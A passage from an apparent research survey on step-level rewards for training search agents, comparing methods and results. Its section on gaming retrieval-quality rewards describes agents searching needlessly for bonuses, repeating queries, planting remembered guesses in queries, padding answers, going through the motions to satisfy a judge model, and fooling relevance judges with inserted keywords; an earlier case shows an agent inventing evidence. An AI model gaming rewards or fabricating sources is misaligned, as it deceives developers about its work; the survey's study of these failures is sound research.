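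CIPO normalises these scores and the outcome reward separately, then gives each turn the sum of its own reward and all later ones. Guo and colleagues' formulas assign each score to the turn that issued the search, not to the next turn, when the agent reasons about the results. CIPO may therefore mostly train the agent to find influential passages, much as the coverage rewards improved searching more than reading.

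Guo and colleagues trained 3- and 7-billion-parameter models on four question sets and tested them on the seven usual test sets. The table below shows results for the larger model. The last two columns give the share of attempts that used evidence supporting the answer and the share that used irrelevant evidence.

| Training reward | Average F1 | Used supporting evidence | Used irrelevant evidence |
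|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 0.372 | 21.9% | 11.3% |
| Masking score only | 0.430 | 48.5% | 28.9% |
| Both | 0.504 | 60.7% | 9.1% |

By itself, the masking score made the agent more responsive to all retrieved text, including irrelevant text. Adding the outcome reward made it more selective, presumably because following irrelevant passages tends to produce wrong answers.

CIPO's gain in F1 over outcome-only training is probably smaller than the 13 points shown in the table. The outcome-only figures there are identical to those of the Search-R1 baseline, while GRPO averaged 0.429 in a separate comparison using the same model. CIPO's lead over that GRPO result is 7.5 points. The strongest search-agent baseline, IGPO, averaged 0.457.

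A GPT-5.5 judge also read the attempts and decided whether retrieved evidence or prior knowledge had mainly driven the reasoning. It attributed 70.2% of CIPO's right answers to evidence, compared with 59.4% of IGPO's. IGPO's reliance on prior knowledge increased during training, while CIPO's declined. However, these judgments are based on what the agents wrote, which may look consistent without reflecting what produced their answers.

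### SOAR: a right answer with invented evidence

Huang and colleagues motivate SOAR partly with a case in which Search-R1 was asked where the Louisiana Purchase was signed in 1803. It retrieved three passages, which covered the price, the date of the treaty and its ratification, but not the place of signing. The agent then made up evidence, writing that it knew from the search results that the treaty was signed in Paris. It earned the full outcome reward because "Paris" was correct.

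SOAR makes the agent's own knowledge visible. Whenever the agent sends a query, the search engine returns three passages, and the same model separately lists facts it remembers. It does this from the query alone, so its earlier reasoning can't influence the list. The agent receives both sets under the labels "external" and "internal". Before answering, it has to declare which source it is using. The reward is

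$$R=R_{\text{EM}}+0.2\,R_{\text{format}}+0.1\,R_{\text{match}},$$

where the match reward is 1 if the answer agrees with the declared source, normally by an exact match of the wording.

The separation can help an agent detect that its memory is unreliable. When SOAR's agent was asked which of two films came out first, it recalled 1978 as the release date of *The Original Latin Kings of Comedy*. Its first search returned nothing about the film, so it searched again, found 2002 and answered correctly. Search-R1 relied on the 1978 date and answered incorrectly.

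SOAR averaged 0.414 exact match over seven question sets with a 3-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.372 for Search-R1 and 0.386 for AutoRefine, the best baseline. With a 7-billion-parameter model, SOAR averaged 0.448, Search-R1 0.415 and AutoRefine 0.425. The next table shows what each part of SOAR contributed with the smaller model. The ungrounded shares in the table come from the judge model described earlier.

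| Agent | Exact match, multi-hop sets | Ungrounded, all answers | Ungrounded, right answers | Ungrounded, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 0.294 | 16.1% | 7.6% | 24.1% |
| Separate sources, no match reward | 0.319 | 6.8% | 2.8% | 10.8% |
| Full SOAR | 0.333 | 4.1% | 1.3% | 6.9% |

Much of the fall in ungrounded answers may be due to how the judge counted them. The judge was instructed to check whether an answer depended on facts in the block of supplied information. In SOAR, that block also contains facts the model remembered, and Huang and colleagues don't report removing them. An answer from memory could therefore count as ungrounded for Search-R1 but grounded for SOAR. This problem doesn't affect the gain in accuracy.

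The match reward doesn't test dependence either. If both sources contain "Paris", the agent earns the reward whichever one it declares. It also earns the same reward for correctly declaring "internal" as for correctly declaring "external", so SOAR encourages agents to be accurate about their sources but doesn't specifically encourage them to use retrieved evidence.

### When an agent should ignore the text

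Removal tests can underestimate how carefully an agent read. If the agent already knows a fact and also finds it in a passage, removing the passage doesn't change its answer. This is common. In Search-G1's experiments with the smaller model on Natural Questions, 45% of 3,663 sampled correct answers stayed the same after the evidence was deleted.

Yet when Cheng and colleagues replaced the true answer in the documents with a false one, every agent in their table changed at least 93% of its right answers. Apparently, the agents could give many of these answers without evidence, but not when the evidence contradicted them. The replacement test counts giving up the original answer as a success, even though the agent has abandoned a true answer because of a false document. That is a reasonable way to measure dependence on evidence, but a developer who rewarded it directly would train agents to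 be gullible.

Whether an agent should follow an altered fact depends on where the fact appears. In EchoSpec, Yang and colleagues add false copies to the corpus, which should not change the agent's answer. But if they rewrite the primary passage, which originally stated the answer, the agent should give the new answer. Eight false copies overturned 58% to 73% of previously correct answers across the models and trained search agents they tested.

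Much of this seems to happen because agents fail to find the primary passage. In a closer study, three agents switched 25% to 34% of their previously right answers to the false one when they had retrieved the primary passage, compared with 70% to 85% when they hadn't. Part of this difference may be because the questions on which agents found the passage were easier. Training with EchoSpec lowered the share of overturned answers from 59% to 29% for a 7-billion-parameter model. But the trained agent still answered only 17% of all questions correctly when the corpus contained eight false copies, up from 5.5%.

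To test a case where the agent should prefer its memory, SOAR's researchers replaced the right evidence with misleading text for 5% of the training questions, all of which the model could answer without searching. Average exact match for the larger model fell from 0.415 to 0.376 with Search-R1 and from 0.448 to 0.429 with SOAR. The Search-R1 agent seems to have started relying on memory for uncorrupted questions too, and its rate of ungrounded answers rose from 16.1% to 18.2%.

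Rewards for dependence can also reinforce reliance on spurious features. If the agent copies "McComb, Mississippi" from the passage about railways, deleting the retrieved text would change its answer, so an accurate Search-G1 readout would give it a high reliance score. CIPO would give a high score to reasoning that mentions the place, because the passage makes that reasoning more likely. In SOAR, the agent could declare "external" and earn the match reward, since the retrieved text contains the answer. All three methods could therefore reward the shortcut as much as careful reading. To distinguish them, a reward would have to include edits that should not change the answer, such as adding an irrelevant place name or changing only the format. Meng and colleagues use such edits to test their agents, but not to train them.

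## How an agent can game a retrieval-quality reward

An agent may first copy "McComb, Mississippi" from the passage about railways by accident, but if copying it raises a retrieval-quality reward, training makes the copying more common. The agent can game the reward without knowing about it or intending to cheat.

In the table below, "observed" means researchers saw the behaviour in a trained agent, and "inferred" means only that the formula would reward it.

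| What earns the reward | What the agent does instead | Sign in the training data | Change that blocks it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each valid search | Searches on after finding what it needs | Searches rise but accuracy doesn't | A bonus that shrinks or stops | Observed in a video agent and a judge model |
| Evidence held after each search | Retrieves the same passages again | Results of successive searches overlap more | Payment for new evidence only | Inferred |
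| Passages containing the answer | Puts a remembered answer in the query | Queries name things found in neither the question nor earlier results | Removing the guess before scoring the search | Observed, but may be legitimate |
| A better query than the last one | Submits an empty or malformed query | More queries return nothing | A fixed penalty for invalid queries | Inferred |
| The answer's wording in the agent's notes | Lists several guesses | Notes get longer | A length limit | Inferred for notes, observed for final answers |
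| A judge model's approval | Goes through the motions of good work | The judge's scores rise faster than accuracy | Rule-based checks | Observed in a coding agent |
| Fewer searches | Answers from memory | Searches fall even on questions that need them | A penalty for surplus searches only | Inferred |

### A bonus for every search

*Seg-ReSearch* (2026) trains an agent to find and outline objects in videos. The agent searches the web when a request mentions something outside the model's knowledge, such as "the new Tesla". In one version, it earned a fixed bonus for each correctly formatted search, whether or not the search was useful. It quickly learned to search far more often, but its outlining score was 41.1, about the same as the 41.3 it reached with no reward for intermediate steps.

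A tapering bonus worked better. If the agent takes k correctly formatted actions, including its answer, it earns half of

$$1-0.3^{\min(k,10)}.$$

The tapering bonus adds 0.7 for the first action, 0.21 for the second and 0.063 for the third. With it, the agent settled at about 2.5 searches and scored 46.0. Training used only 100 examples, and the score without a process reward varied between 38.5 and 41.7 depending on how many of those examples the agent received. The fixed bonus was therefore not clearly worse than no bonus, but it failed to produce most of the improvement seen with the tapering bonus.

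Tapering the bonus is less reliable when every attempt at a question earns the same answer reward. Suppose four attempts use two searches each and a fifth uses four. The two extra searches add only 0.012 to the fifth attempt's reward. But GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so that attempt still gets an advantage of +1.79 and the others get −0.45, the same advantages a fixed bonus would give. Seg-ReSearch probably has few such ties because its answer reward includes a graded score for the chosen video frame, but ties are common when the answer reward is exact match.

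*LexiHorizon* (2026) stops increasing its bonus for tool calls after 30 calls. Further searches add nothing to the bonus, even in a tied group, but needless searches below the limit can still increase it. A low limit would discourage needless searches more effectively but would give the agent no extra encouragement on hard questions, such as the one about the scenic road near Kingston, which took a successful agent 41 rounds.

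Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OPENREWARD*, saw over-searching in a different kind of agent, a judge model that can look things up before choosing the better of two long answers. The judge received a bonus for choosing suitable search tools. It searched excessively in both training and testing when it could get this bonus even after a wrong judgment, but with no reward for using tools, it mostly stopped searching and judged from memory. Giving the bonus only after a correct judgment avoided both problems, and doubling that bonus made no significant difference. Hu and colleagues describe the over-searching as reward hacking, but they show reward curves rather than search counts, so it is unclear how much extra searching the judge did.

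### Finding the same evidence again

An agent can also collect reward by repeating one successful query. As an earlier example showed, if the reward after each search equals the share of the evidence found so far, this can earn as much as finding all the evidence. Developers seem to have anticipated the problem from the reward formula, and most coverage rewards count only increases in coverage.

*Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) applies the same idea to facts that the agent writes into a store. If Φ is the estimated value of the store, the reward for a step is

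$$r_t=\Phi(s_t)-\Phi(s_{t-1}).$$

Over a whole attempt, these rewards add up to the final value minus the starting value, so steps that bring the agent back to the same value earn nothing overall. The method splits each reward between the step that recorded the fact and the search that found it. It also penalises repeated searches and gives no outcome reward, even for a correct answer, if the store is empty.

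An agent that already knows the answer could satisfy the empty-store rule by recording one trivial fact. If only new evidence is rewarded, an agent also earns nothing for checking a claim against a second source. Shah and Ozgur's agents already rarely searched further when sources disagreed. A penalty for repetition could make agents do so even less, since a second source on the same subject will often repeat much of the first.

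Repetition isn't proof of gaming either, since an agent may repeat itself only because it is stuck. In *QREF*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 review 300 attempts by an existing search agent, WebSailor-32B, at hard web questions. More than 20% of the agent's batches of queries contained several queries that differed only in wording. Failed attempts had about three times as many batches with redundant or vague queries as successful attempts did.

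### Four training methods compared

Zhao and colleagues provide the best evidence on how step rewards change a search agent's habits. Using their repaired corpus and the same 9,000 questions, they compared four methods within one GRPO framework:

- **Search-R1** uses only the outcome reward.
- **GiGPO** compares steps that different attempts took from similar situations.
- **IGPO** rewards each search for making the right answer more probable.
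- **Tree-GRPO** branches an attempt partway through and compares the branches.

The experiments used three models and two formats for search requests: Hermes, a structured format that matched the instruction-trained models' earlier training, and Search-R1's text markers. The table gives average exact match over five question sets, with searches per question in parentheses.

| Model and format | Search-R1 | GiGPO | IGPO | Tree-GRPO |
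|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Hermes | 49.49 (1.72) | 47.23 (1.62) | 49.12 (2.99) | 44.63 (2.07) |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Hermes | 45.20 (2.09) | 44.58 (1.58) | 33.77 (2.72) | 41.81 (2.01) |
| Qwen3-8B, text markers | 42.40 (2.13) | 45.44 (1.61) | 42.87 (1.92) | 44.87 (2.08) |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, text markers | 39.60 (2.11) | 41.21 (1.67) | 38.13 (2.01) | 41.26 (1.88) |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base, text markers | 45.52 (1.99) | 43.54 (1.61) | 29.70 (1.00) | 40.53 (1.74) |

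Outcome-only training had the best average in three of the five settings. IGPO varied most, and in the first setting it searched 2.99 times per question, compared with 1.72 for Search-R1.

To find out what the extra searches brought back, Zhao and colleagues ran the Qwen3-8B agents from the first row on 2,000 questions they hadn't used in training. At each step, they also had the untrained model write the next query from the same search history. They compared the two queries on how much annotated evidence each found (recall) and how much of what it returned earlier searches had already returned (overlap).

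| Measure | Search-R1 | GiGPO | IGPO | Tree-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 63.98 | 63.50 | 66.08 | 59.50 |
| Searches per question | 2.00 | 1.67 | 3.00 | 2.05 |
| Recall, trained agent | 37.23% | 49.58% | 43.09% | 39.76% |
| Recall, untrained queries | 41.73% | 40.00% | 43.62% | 42.55% |
| Overlap, trained agent | 4.20% | 10.48% | 40.15% | 26.51% |
| Overlap, untrained queries | 7.87% | 7.64% | 36.02% | 8.66% |

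IGPO's overlap of 40.15% is by far the highest, but the untrained model reached 36.02% when it continued from the same histories. Most of IGPO's overlap therefore seems to come from continuing to search when there is little left to find, and only about four points from how the trained agent words its queries. By the same comparison, Tree-GRPO raised overlap by almost 18 points, so it did more to make queries repetitive.

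Zhao and colleagues attribute these habits to how each method assigns credit. IGPO rewards every search, so when the final answer is wrong and the outcome reward is close to zero, the search rewards dominate the update and train the agent to search more. GiGPO discounts rewards that arrive later, so actions near the end of an attempt get more credit and the agent learns to finish sooner.

This looks more like a biased incentive than deliberate exploitation. IGPO's gains in probability add up to the total change over the attempt, so a search that returns only familiar passages receives almost no reward but also no penalty. An agent that would probably answer wrongly can expect little reward from answering now and might gain some from another search, so the formula encourages it to keep searching. Nothing in the results suggests that the agent found a way to raise the probability without retrieving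 information. Its extra searches may even have helped, since it had the highest exact-match score on the 2,000 questions.

The incentive didn't always lead to more searching. IGPO searched less than Search-R1 in three of the five settings, and with the base model it averaged exactly one search per question. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a weak model's estimate of the answer's probability is too noisy to guide training. Outcome-only training can also lead to many searches. When Zhao and colleagues raised the limit from four searches to 32, both Search-R1 and IGPO averaged about eight, and both scored around five points lower than under the shorter limit. So a rising search count isn't enough to show that an agent is gaming a step reward. A better test would be to stop each attempt before its last search, ask for the answer, and see whether accuracy falls.

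### Searching for a remembered answer

If a search earns reward for returning passages that contain the answer, the agent can improve its chances by putting a guess in the query. An agent that remembers that Britney Spears comes from McComb could search for "McComb, Mississippi" and retrieve a passage about railways. The search earns the reward because the passage contains the answer, even though the passage doesn't support the claim that Spears comes from there.

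Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2025) observed guesses of this kind in *DeepRetrieval*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write search queries and rewarded it based on how high the first passage containing the answer ranked. Afterwards, they used another language model to find and remove information in the queries that must have come from memory.

| Question set | Queries containing remembered information | Answer in top result, original question | Answer in top result, trained model's query |
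|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 22.1% | 21.9% | 35.5% |
| TriviaQA | 41.5% | 48.2% | 58.4% |
| SQuAD | 4.6% | 36.5% | 38.5% |

Removing the guesses from the queries eliminated much of the improvement on TriviaQA, but performance on Natural Questions stayed fairly strong. Jiang and colleagues call this behaviour adaptive, because the model guesses most on the questions where guessing helps. Guessing is reasonable for a system whose only job is to find the right page, but when an agent is supposed to get its answer from evidence, the reward partly measures parametric memory. Training may not have created this behaviour, though, since GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also put guesses in their queries without this training.

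A developer could remove guesses from a query before scoring the search, as Jiang and colleagues did in their analysis. This would take an extra model call for every query and would discourage a legitimate way of searching. An agent that suspects a bus depot is in Kingston can reasonably search for Kingston to see whether the other clues fit. The developer would have to make the filter allow names that came from earlier passages and decide how it should treat the agent's own hypotheses.

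Chen, Wang and colleagues rely on an instruction instead. QREF is a separate model that rewrites another agent's queries, and its guidelines forbid it to add answers from outside the agent's current reasoning. Its reward compares the rewritten queries with the originals on a list of people, places and things that the search should turn up. Each one counts as follows:

| Original queries | Rewritten queries | Score |
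|---|---|---|
| Miss it | Find it | +1 |
| Find it | Find it | +0.1 |
| Miss it | Miss it | −0.2 |
| Find it | Miss it | −0.8 |

When a query returns ten results, it counts as finding an item only if at least three of them mention it, so a single stray mention earns no reward. But a query that names the item would probably pass. The formula doesn't check for this, so reinforcement learning could gradually weaken the instruction's effect on the agent.

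### Empty and malformed queries

The same table would also let an agent skip the work of rewriting. If the original queries missed everything, an empty rewrite would score −0.2, the same as a serious rewrite that fails. Chen, Wang and colleagues therefore give −1 for any output that contains no usable query. They also give −1 if at least half of the queries return nothing and the score is already negative. They added the penalty as a precaution and don't report an agent learning to submit empty queries.

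The second condition could discourage precise searches. A search for an exact phrase in quotation marks, or one restricted to a single website, often returns nothing even when it was worth trying. QREF's guidelines recommend both kinds of search where they improve precision, but its penalty makes them riskier.

Training with this reward seems to have improved the queries. The rewriter learned first by imitating examples and then by reinforcement learning. When the search agent Tongyi DeepResearch used it on BrowseComp, the share of queries with no useful results fell from 62.2% after imitation to 36.4% after reinforcement learning, and accuracy rose from 44.4% to 45.6%. However, results counted as useful if another language model kept at least one of them as relevant, and models that judge relevance have their own weaknesses.

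### Text that satisfies a matching rule or a judge

Some rewards depend on what the agent writes about its search results. In AutoRefine, the system from *Search and Refine During Think* (2025), the agent summarises the retrieved documents before it continues, and it can earn a reward if these notes contain every part of the reference answer. The rule doesn't compare the notes with the documents, so an agent could write down an answer it remembers or, if the question asks for a city, list five likely ones. A correct final answer already earns full reward, so doing this would increase the reward only when the final answer was wrong.

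*R1-Searcher++* (2025) reports a model doing this with its final answers, though no experiment seems to have shown an agent doing it with its notes. The answer reward required only that the reference answer appear somewhere in the response, and the model learned to write longer responses that were more likely to include it. The fix was to mark any answer longer than ten words as wrong. This also penalises correct answers that need more words, and an agent can still fit two or three guesses within the limit. For AutoRefine's notes, a stricter check would count an answer only if its wording also appeared in a retrieved document, but the railway passage would pass that check too.

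Agents can learn which behavior a judge model rewards, even though a judge may be harder to satisfy than a matching rule. *Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) trained coding agents with a reward for completing each stage of a plan, scored partly by a judge model. If a stage called for repeated attempts to fix a fault, an agent could run the same test several times without fixing anything, and the judge might score this as persistence. Other such behaviors included printing text to the screen and rereading files for no purpose.

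To stop this, Wang, Friedland and colleagues added fixed rules that detect patterns such as the same command several times in a row. In groups where stage rewards apply, a step in a successful attempt normally gets 1.5 if the judge approves its stage, but it gets −1 if a rule flags the step. The rules can only lower the reward, so the agent can't gain reward by satisfying them.

The table shows the effect of the rules over 30 training steps with a 9-billion-parameter model.

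| Agent | Software problems solved | Repeated commands |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.0% | baseline |
| Trained without the rules | 49.4% | 66.8% more |
| Trained with the rules | 56.0% | almost none |

The agent that gamed the judge still solved more problems than it had before training. A developer who looked only at accuracy could have concluded that the reward was working as intended.

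Fixed rules catch only the patterns that developers thought to list. For example, a rule against identical queries would miss a change from "Britney Spears birthplace" to "where was Britney Spears born". A rule that compared meanings would catch it, but might also penalise useful rewording after a failed query. Rules also can't determine whether a passage supports an answer, so they protect a judge from crude tricks but don't make it more accurate.

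### Fooling a model that judges relevance

Relevance rewards depend on a judge that can tell whether a passage is relevant to the question. In *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2025) tested nine language models released in 2023 and 2024 on 4,222 search results. Human assessors had already rated these results and judged about 33% of them relevant.

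The table shows results for the larger models with a simple prompt. The last column gives J, the measure of judge quality from the discussion of step judges. J is the share of good items that a judge approves minus the share of bad items it approves. The values here are approximate because they are calculated from the published precision figures.

| Judge | Passages it called relevant | Share of those that humans also called relevant | J |
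|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32% | 69% | 0.52 |
| GPT-4 | 53% | 56% | 0.54 |
| LLaMA3 70B | 63% | 49% | 0.45 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 61% | 49% | 0.44 |
| Command-R+ | 84% | 39% | 0.22 |

All five are well above zero, so the models could still train an agent in the right direction if their mistakes were random. But the passages they wrongly called relevant tended to contain more of the query's words than those they correctly rejected.

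Alaofi and colleagues then tested this directly. They made passages of 100 random words and inserted the search query among them. With the simple prompt, GPT-4 gave about 26% of these passages the top rating, which is meant for passages that contain the exact answer. More detailed prompts reduced the problem. Real but irrelevant passages with the query inserted fooled the models more often, though usually into giving only the lowest positive rating. GPT-4o resisted most of these tricks, especially the random words. GPT-4 and GPT-4o have almost the same J, but stray keywords fool GPT-4 much more easily.

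The models were better at resisting planted text. When each passage began with a statement that it was dedicated to the query and contained the exact answer, most of the larger models, except Command-R+, correctly rejected all the random passages but made some errors on real irrelevant ones. *Illusions of Relevance* (2025) finds that injected content can also manipulate retrievers and rerankers, the models that find and sort passages. It describes earlier work that manipulated some rerankers by adding words such as "relevant" and "true" to a passage.

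A search agent can choose queries that return passages the judge overrates, even though it can't edit the passages themselves. R3-RAG's judge, for example, compares documents with the original question. An agent could copy the question into every query, retrieve passages that repeat its words, and score well without getting closer to the second or third fact needed to answer it. Rajapakse and de Rijke's reward scores the model's own reasoning for relevance, so the model could score well by restating the question. Both strategies are inferences, and no published experiment seems to test whether agents learn them.

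Newer judges may be less vulnerable to manipulation than the models in these tests. But judges used in training must score many thousands of searches, so developers often choose small ones, as in R3-RAG and TIRESRAG-R1. Before training, developers could insert the question into irrelevant passages and check whether the scores rise. This test takes little compute, and they could repeat it on the passages that the trained agent retrieves.

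### Penalties that discourage necessary searches

Penalizing each search prevents needless ones, but it also lets the agent raise its reward by no longer searching. *HiPRAG* (2025) warns that simple penalties can suppress retrieval and harm performance on questions that require outside knowledge. The penalty for needless tool calls discussed earlier carries the same risk if the judge knows more than the agent does. Even a small penalty can have a large effect under GRPO, because if every attempt at a question is right, differences in the number of searches determine all the advantages, just as they do with a small bonus.

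*SAAS* (2026) therefore treats questions differently. If the model can answer a question without searching, each search costs α. If it can't, only surplus searches cost anything:

$$R_{\text{search}}=-\alpha\max(0,\,N-N_{\min}),$$

where N is the number of searches in the attempt and N_min is the fewest used by any correct attempt in the group. The penalty applies only when the answer is fully correct.

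This protects necessary searches only if the shortest correct attempt was sound. Suppose one attempt at the fragrance question copies "McComb, Mississippi" after a single search, while another identifies the singer and then searches for her birthplace. Both answers are correct, so N_min is 1. With α = 0.1, the careful attempt earns 0.9 and the shortcut earns 1, whereas the outcome reward alone would have given them equal scores.

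HiPRAG rewards the share of good steps in an attempt instead of counting searches. Once the answer and format are both correct, the reward is

$$R=1+\lambda\,\frac{\text{good steps}}{\text{all steps}}.$$

An agent that makes one useful search and one needless search gets half of the bonus. It could get the full bonus by dropping the needless search, as intended. But if the formula counts easy reasoning steps as good, the agent could instead keep the needless search and add two such steps, raising its share of the bonus from 1/2 to 3/4.

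An agent that stops searching on questions it can't answer from memory may look more efficient when judged by its average number of searches, especially if it also drops needless searches elsewhere. Developers can tell whether it is dropping needed or needless searches by testing the model without a search engine before training, then tracking searches and accuracy on the questions it got wrong in that test.

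## Tying retrieval-quality rewards to the final answer

Several of the tricks just described raise a retrieval score even when the answer is wrong. Developers can limit these tricks by counting the retrieval score only, or mainly, when the answer is right. They have combined the retrieval and answer scores in several ways, which differ in how they treat shortcuts.

### Four cases

Let r be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let q be a retrieval score between 0 and 1. Adding a retrieval bonus with weight w gives an attempt a reward of r + wq. *HiPRAG* and the Citation-aware Rubric Rewards of Zhang and colleagues add the bonus only for right answers, so the reward becomes r + wrq. Multiplying the two scores gives rq. PPR, which Xu and colleagues built around a step judge, gives a reward of q + r − 1 to each step before the answer.

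*Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Wang, Xi and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called CW-GRPO, which leaves the outcome reward alone and changes only how much of the resulting advantage each search receives. *STAMP* does the same more gently.

The table assumes that good retrieval scores 0.9, poor retrieval scores 0.2 and w is 0.25.

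| Rule | What it applies to | Right answer, good retrieval | Right answer, poor retrieval | Wrong answer, good retrieval | Wrong answer, poor retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | Whole attempt | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain addition | Whole attempt | 1.23 | 1.05 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| Bonus for right answers only | Whole attempt | 1.23 | 1.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Multiplication | Whole attempt | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
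| PPR | Each step | +0.9 | +0.2 | −0.1 | −0.8 |
| CW-GRPO | Each search | Credit raised | Credit cut to zero if another search was good | Penalty unchanged | Penalty unchanged |
| STAMP | Each search | Credit raised by up to 10% | Credit unchanged | Penalty reduced by up to 10% | Penalty unchanged |

The column for a right answer with poor retrieval covers attempts that use a shortcut to reach the right answer without evidence. Multiplication removes most of the reward for such an attempt, while either kind of bonus leaves it with at least 1. Plain addition is the only rule that gives a positive reward for good retrieval when the answer is wrong.

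### A bonus for right answers only

Let A be 1 if the answer is right and F be 1 if the attempt follows the required format. HiPRAG's full reward is

$$R=0.8A+0.2F+0.4\,AF\,\frac{\text{good steps}}{\text{all steps}}.$$

A well-formatted correct answer receives a reward between 1 and 1.4, while a well-formatted wrong answer receives 0.2 however good the agent's steps were. The agent therefore has to learn to answer correctly before the quality of its steps affects the reward.

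To judge a search, the software asks the same model the agent's query separately, without any passages. If the model's answer matches what the agent concluded from the search, the search counts as needless. A step without a search counts as bad if a judge model finds an error in it. The search test checks whether the agent needed to search, but not whether the passage supported the conclusion. An agent that copies "McComb, Mississippi" from the passage about railways would get full credit for that search if the model gives a different answer on its own.

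*HiPRAG* reports results for several bonus weights with a 3-billion-parameter model. An answer counts as right if it contains the reference answer.

| Bonus weight | Accuracy | Needless searches | Steps without a search that contain an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.3% | 6.1% | 47.5% |
| 0.2 | 59.6% | 5.5% | 44.5% |
| 0.4 | 64.1% | 4.9% | 38.1% |
| 0.6 | 62.5% | 5.2% | 39.0% |

The suggested reason for the drop at 0.6 is that differences in step quality among right answers begin to dominate training. The agent then tends to make short, cautious plans and is less likely to add a step that might correct a mistake. Most of the gain at 0.4 seems to come from discouraging false claims from memory. Accuracy was 63.3% when the bonus was based only on steps without a search, and 58.8% when it was based only on searches.

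Zhang and colleagues use a slightly different formula for Citation-aware Rubric Rewards:

$$R=r\,(1-\alpha+\alpha\hat q),$$

where q̂ is the attempt's rubric score divided by the highest score in its group. With α = 0, this is the plain outcome reward, and with α = 1 it is multiplication. Their 4-billion-parameter model averaged 28.7% over four web-search benchmarks with α = 0, 30.8% with 0.1, 36.6% with 0.3 and 32.4% with 0.5. Performance was already falling well before the formula reached multiplication.

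They also tried giving the rubric reward to wrong answers, which lowered the average to 27.1%, below that of the outcome reward alone. They explain that when a group contains few right answers, or many attempts that ran out of space and scored zero, some wrong answers get a positive advantage. Huang and colleagues' coverage bonus, by contrast, helped slightly even though wrong answers could earn it. Huang and colleagues used easier questions than these web-search tasks, so their agent probably had more right answers to learn from.

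Withholding the bonus from wrong answers also leaves the agent without help on questions it always gets wrong, even if one attempt found nearly all the evidence.

The benefit of rubric rewards also seems to depend on the training setup. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, rubric rewards raised a 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy on BrowseComp from 18.9% to 24.8%. *STAMP* reports a rerun with the same base model but different training questions and a different judge. In the rerun, BrowseComp accuracy was 18.9% with the outcome reward and 18.3% with rubric rewards added. Across three benchmarks, the figures were 24.1% and 23.6%. Neither study repeated its training runs, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement is due to chance.

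### Moving credit between searches

In CW-GRPO, a judge model marks each search round yes or no on whether it found new, relevant evidence and whether its reasoning was correct. A round counts as useful only if both marks are yes. When the final answer is right, the useful rounds share all of the credit for searching, and the answer keeps its usual advantage.

Suppose an attempt with an advantage of +1.095 makes three searches, two of which are useful. Each useful search gets 1.5 times the usual credit, or +1.64, and the other gets nothing, so the total credit stays the same. When the answer is wrong, every search gets the same penalty, because the corpus may have lacked the evidence, in which case no particular search caused the failure.

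This method can't reduce an attempt's total credit. If an attempt makes only one search, that search gets all the credit whether or not it was useful. If none of several searches was useful, the formula divides the credit equally. In the fragrance example, the shortcut would therefore keep its +1.095 for both the query and the answer.

Wang and colleagues tested CW-GRPO on 400 questions that a 72-billion-parameter model had answered incorrectly. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 31.4% with CW-GRPO and 29.9% with ordinary GRPO, a difference of six right answers. When they varied how strongly the method concentrated credit on useful rounds, scores on the Natural Questions part of the test ranged from 27.0% to 35.5% with no clear pattern, so the 1.5-point gain could easily be chance. Using only one of the two marks gave 28.6% or 29.2%, slightly worse than ordinary GRPO.

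STAMP requires the agent to cite its sources. A judge model checks whether the cited pages support the names and facts that the agent had to discover, and the program credits the action that first brought up each supporting page. Each name or fact is worth 0.03, with a limit of 0.10 per step. If c is a step's credit and A is the attempt's advantage, the step's new advantage is

$$A\,(1+\operatorname{sign}(A)\,c).$$

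A step with a credit of 0.06 gets +1.16 instead of +1.095 in a correct attempt, and −0.69 instead of −0.73 in a failed one. The adjustment never changes the sign, so training still discourages a good search in a failed attempt, but slightly less strongly.

Crediting search steps by the final outcome is imprecise. In STAMP's data, 83.5% of the steps in right attempts retrieved none of the expected evidence, while 7.0% of the steps in wrong attempts did retrieve some. With STAMP's adjustment to step credit, overall accuracy on three benchmarks rose from 24.1% to 26.7%, but the result is sensitive to the limit on credit per step.

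| Training | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH (Chinese) | xbench-DS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 18.9% | 30.8% | 70.0% |
| STAMP, limit of 0.05 | 17.9% | 29.1% | 71.0% |
| STAMP, limit of 0.10 | 20.9% | 36.3% | 73.0% |
| STAMP, limit of 0.15 | 16.3% | 27.7% | 65.0% |

Only about one step in ten receives any credit, and changing the limit from 0.10 to 0.05 alters the advantage of those steps by at most 5 percentage points. That seems too small to explain a seven-point drop on the Chinese benchmark. Variation between training runs is a more likely explanation, and it could also account for some of the gain at 0.10.

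### PPR's normalisation

PPR gives each step before the answer a reward of

$$\text{step score}+\text{outcome}-1.$$

A step that scores 0.2 before a right answer receives +0.2, and one that scores 0.9 before a wrong answer receives −0.1. The agent therefore gets no positive reward for steps the judge rates highly if its final answer is wrong. Within a failed attempt, good steps are still penalised less than bad ones. R3-RAG's multiplier, described earlier, instead penalises more relevant searches more heavily.

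The 1 in the formula stands for the average step score plus the average outcome. Subtracting it is meant to keep rewards centred on zero, which makes training steadier. Xu and colleagues assume each average is about one half. The averages given earlier, 0.652 for step scores and 0.375 for the smaller agent's exact match, are not very close to one half, but their sum, 1.027, is close to 1.

They compared this rule with three others, using the 3-billion-parameter model. The scores are exact match.

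| How training used the step scores | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | PopQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPR's rule | 0.441 | 0.594 | 0.437 | 0.491 |
| Added to the final reward | 0.367 | 0.568 | 0.404 | 0.446 |
| Rescaled to match the size of the outcome reward | 0.377 | 0.548 | 0.384 | 0.436 |
| Given to each step without normalisation | 0.359 | 0.553 | 0.240 | 0.384 |

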